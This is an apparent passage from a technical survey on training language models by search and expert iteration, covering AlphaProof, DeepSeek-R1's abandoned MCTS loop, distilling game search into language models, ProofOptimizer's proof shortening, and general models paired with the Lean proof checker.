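DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry. People translated the six problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs took up to three days on some problems.

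During those days AlphaProof generated variations of a contest problem, tried to prove them, and kept training on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. In the ordinary loop, a problem gives no training data until the prover solves it. But the prover can probably already solve some of the variations, and their proofs may need similar ideas.

Policy Gradient Search also adapted its network during a game of Hex. It learned from value estimates, while AlphaProof learned from complete, verified proofs of related problems.

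### DeepSeek's attempt with ordinary language

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a similar loop on reasoning in ordinary language and abandoned it, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, its 2025 report on its reasoning model. The researchers had the model divide each answer into marked steps so that MCTS, guided by a pretrained value model, could search over them. They then trained both models on the answers that the search found, and repeated the process.

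The researchers ran into two difficulties when they scaled the method up. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and limiting the number at each point in the tree tended to leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided which steps the search explored, but it was hard to train one that judged unfinished reasoning accurately, and without one the rounds did not build on each other. The researchers concluded that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists, but that using it to improve a language model round after round remains a major challenge.

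DeepSeek gave no measurements for this experiment, so this is a report of one team's experience, not a test of the method. Wei and colleagues list several systems that train language models repeatedly on the results of MCTS. But DeepSeek's two difficulties are what one would expect from removing Lean. Without a checker to reject bad steps, the value model has to do that too.

DeepSeek-R1 itself learned by a simpler method. The model wrote complete answers, and reinforcement learning made the successful ones more likely.

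### Copying a game search into a language model

Molfetta and colleagues avoid both difficulties by keeping the search inside board games. They trained a search program on each of four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, and recorded its searches, each of 50 simulations. Software turned each record into a written explanation of the chosen move, with an alternative, the opponent's likely reply and the resulting positions. The software also replayed every line to check that the moves were legal. A fifth of the 15,600 examples were questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

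The researchers tried two ways of training on these explanations. In the simpler one, the language model learned to write them out. In the other, the model wrote its own answer, and a frozen teacher model that could see the explanation gave its probabilities for each next token. The language model then learned to match those probabilities. Like DAgger, this method corrects the model on its own output. For the smallest model, the first approach raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 30.3, and the second raised it to 36.6.

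A control experiment repeated the second kind of training with examples from a simple rule-based player that did no search. The table gives the average mathematics scores.

| Language model | Before training | Trained on the rule-based player | Trained on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
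| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

For the smallest model, the control produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained, so search accounts for at most a small part of the improvement. The other models gained little or nothing from either kind of training. Qwen3-4B-Base is also the only one of the four not trained to follow instructions, so some of its gain may come from learning to reason briefly and give a final answer in the required form.

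Search had a clearer effect in games that the models had not trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base won 15% of these games before training, 35% after learning from the rule-based player and 45% after learning from search.

The search programs stayed fixed while the language models learned, so this is imitation of a strong teacher and not Expert Iteration.

### Expert iteration without a tree

Many researchers now use "expert iteration" to mean a loop without tree search. The model writes several complete answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them and starts again.

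*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "expert iteration" for training a model to shorten Lean proofs. Provers trained only to be correct often write very long proofs, and one solution to a 2025 Olympiad problem ran to 4,357 lines. Training started with 145,000 proofs. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean discarded those that failed. If the shortest correct version was at least 20% shorter than the original, the pair became a training example. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

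They also tried online reinforcement learning, which rewards the model directly for each proof that is both correct and shorter. The table shows the average reduction in length for proofs of miniF2F problems, with one attempt and with the best of 32 attempts.

| Training | One attempt | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 56.2% |
| One round of expert iteration | 33.4% | 67.0% |
| Two rounds | 45.1% | 70.6% |
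| Three rounds | 49.0% | 72.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% |

Reinforcement learning was much better with a single attempt but slightly worse with 32, because the model's attempts had become more alike. On harder problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the best of 32 attempts shortened proofs by 26.3% after three rounds of expert iteration and by 21.1% after reinforcement learning. This loss of variety matters for later rounds as well as for the final result, because a loop that relies on sampling needs varied samples.

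The method is much simpler without tree search. It needs no value model, its samples can all run in parallel, and it only has to check the final answer. The same loop therefore works for problems with numerical answers and for code with tests, where there is no way to verify an unfinished solution.

In exchange, the expert becomes weaker. Four complete attempts at the five-tactic proof described earlier would succeed about 1% of the time, while a program that checked each step could reach 12%, because it can keep a good beginning and retry only the next step. A problem on which every sample fails produces no training data. Training on a correct answer reinforces all of its steps, including the pointless ones.

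Training a model only on its correct answers doesn't shift probability from the worse ones to the better ones. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 8% and 2% to two correct answers and 90% to wrong ones. If it learned perfectly from its own correct samples, it would give the two answers 80% and 20%. It would always be correct, but it would still produce the first answer four times as often as the second, even if the second were far more elegant. ProofOptimizer avoids this by keeping only the shortest version of each proof. MCTS does so more generally, because it compares the values of the moves at every position.

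### General models and a proof checker

By autumn 2026, general-purpose language models had overtaken specialised provers on the main benchmarks without using tree search. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) connected such models to Lean with a simple program. The model edits a proof, receives Lean's error messages, and continues until the proof passes or the budget runs out. It occasionally summarises its progress and restarts from the summary. The program doesn't train the model or tell it how to divide up the problem.

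With GPT-5.5, the program solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems. Moalla and colleagues left out miniF2F because modern models solve nearly all of it. On 100 formalised research conjectures with known solutions, AlphaProof had solved 50, and the program solved 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, the program also solved 50, at an estimated $0.30 or less per problem.

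These figures don't include training the general models, so the results are weak evidence about which training method is more efficient. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the base model behind provers such as BFS-Prover-V2 took about a thousand times as much computing as their entire pipeline. They consider it an open question whether a small model with tree search can compete with a large general one given the same total computing.
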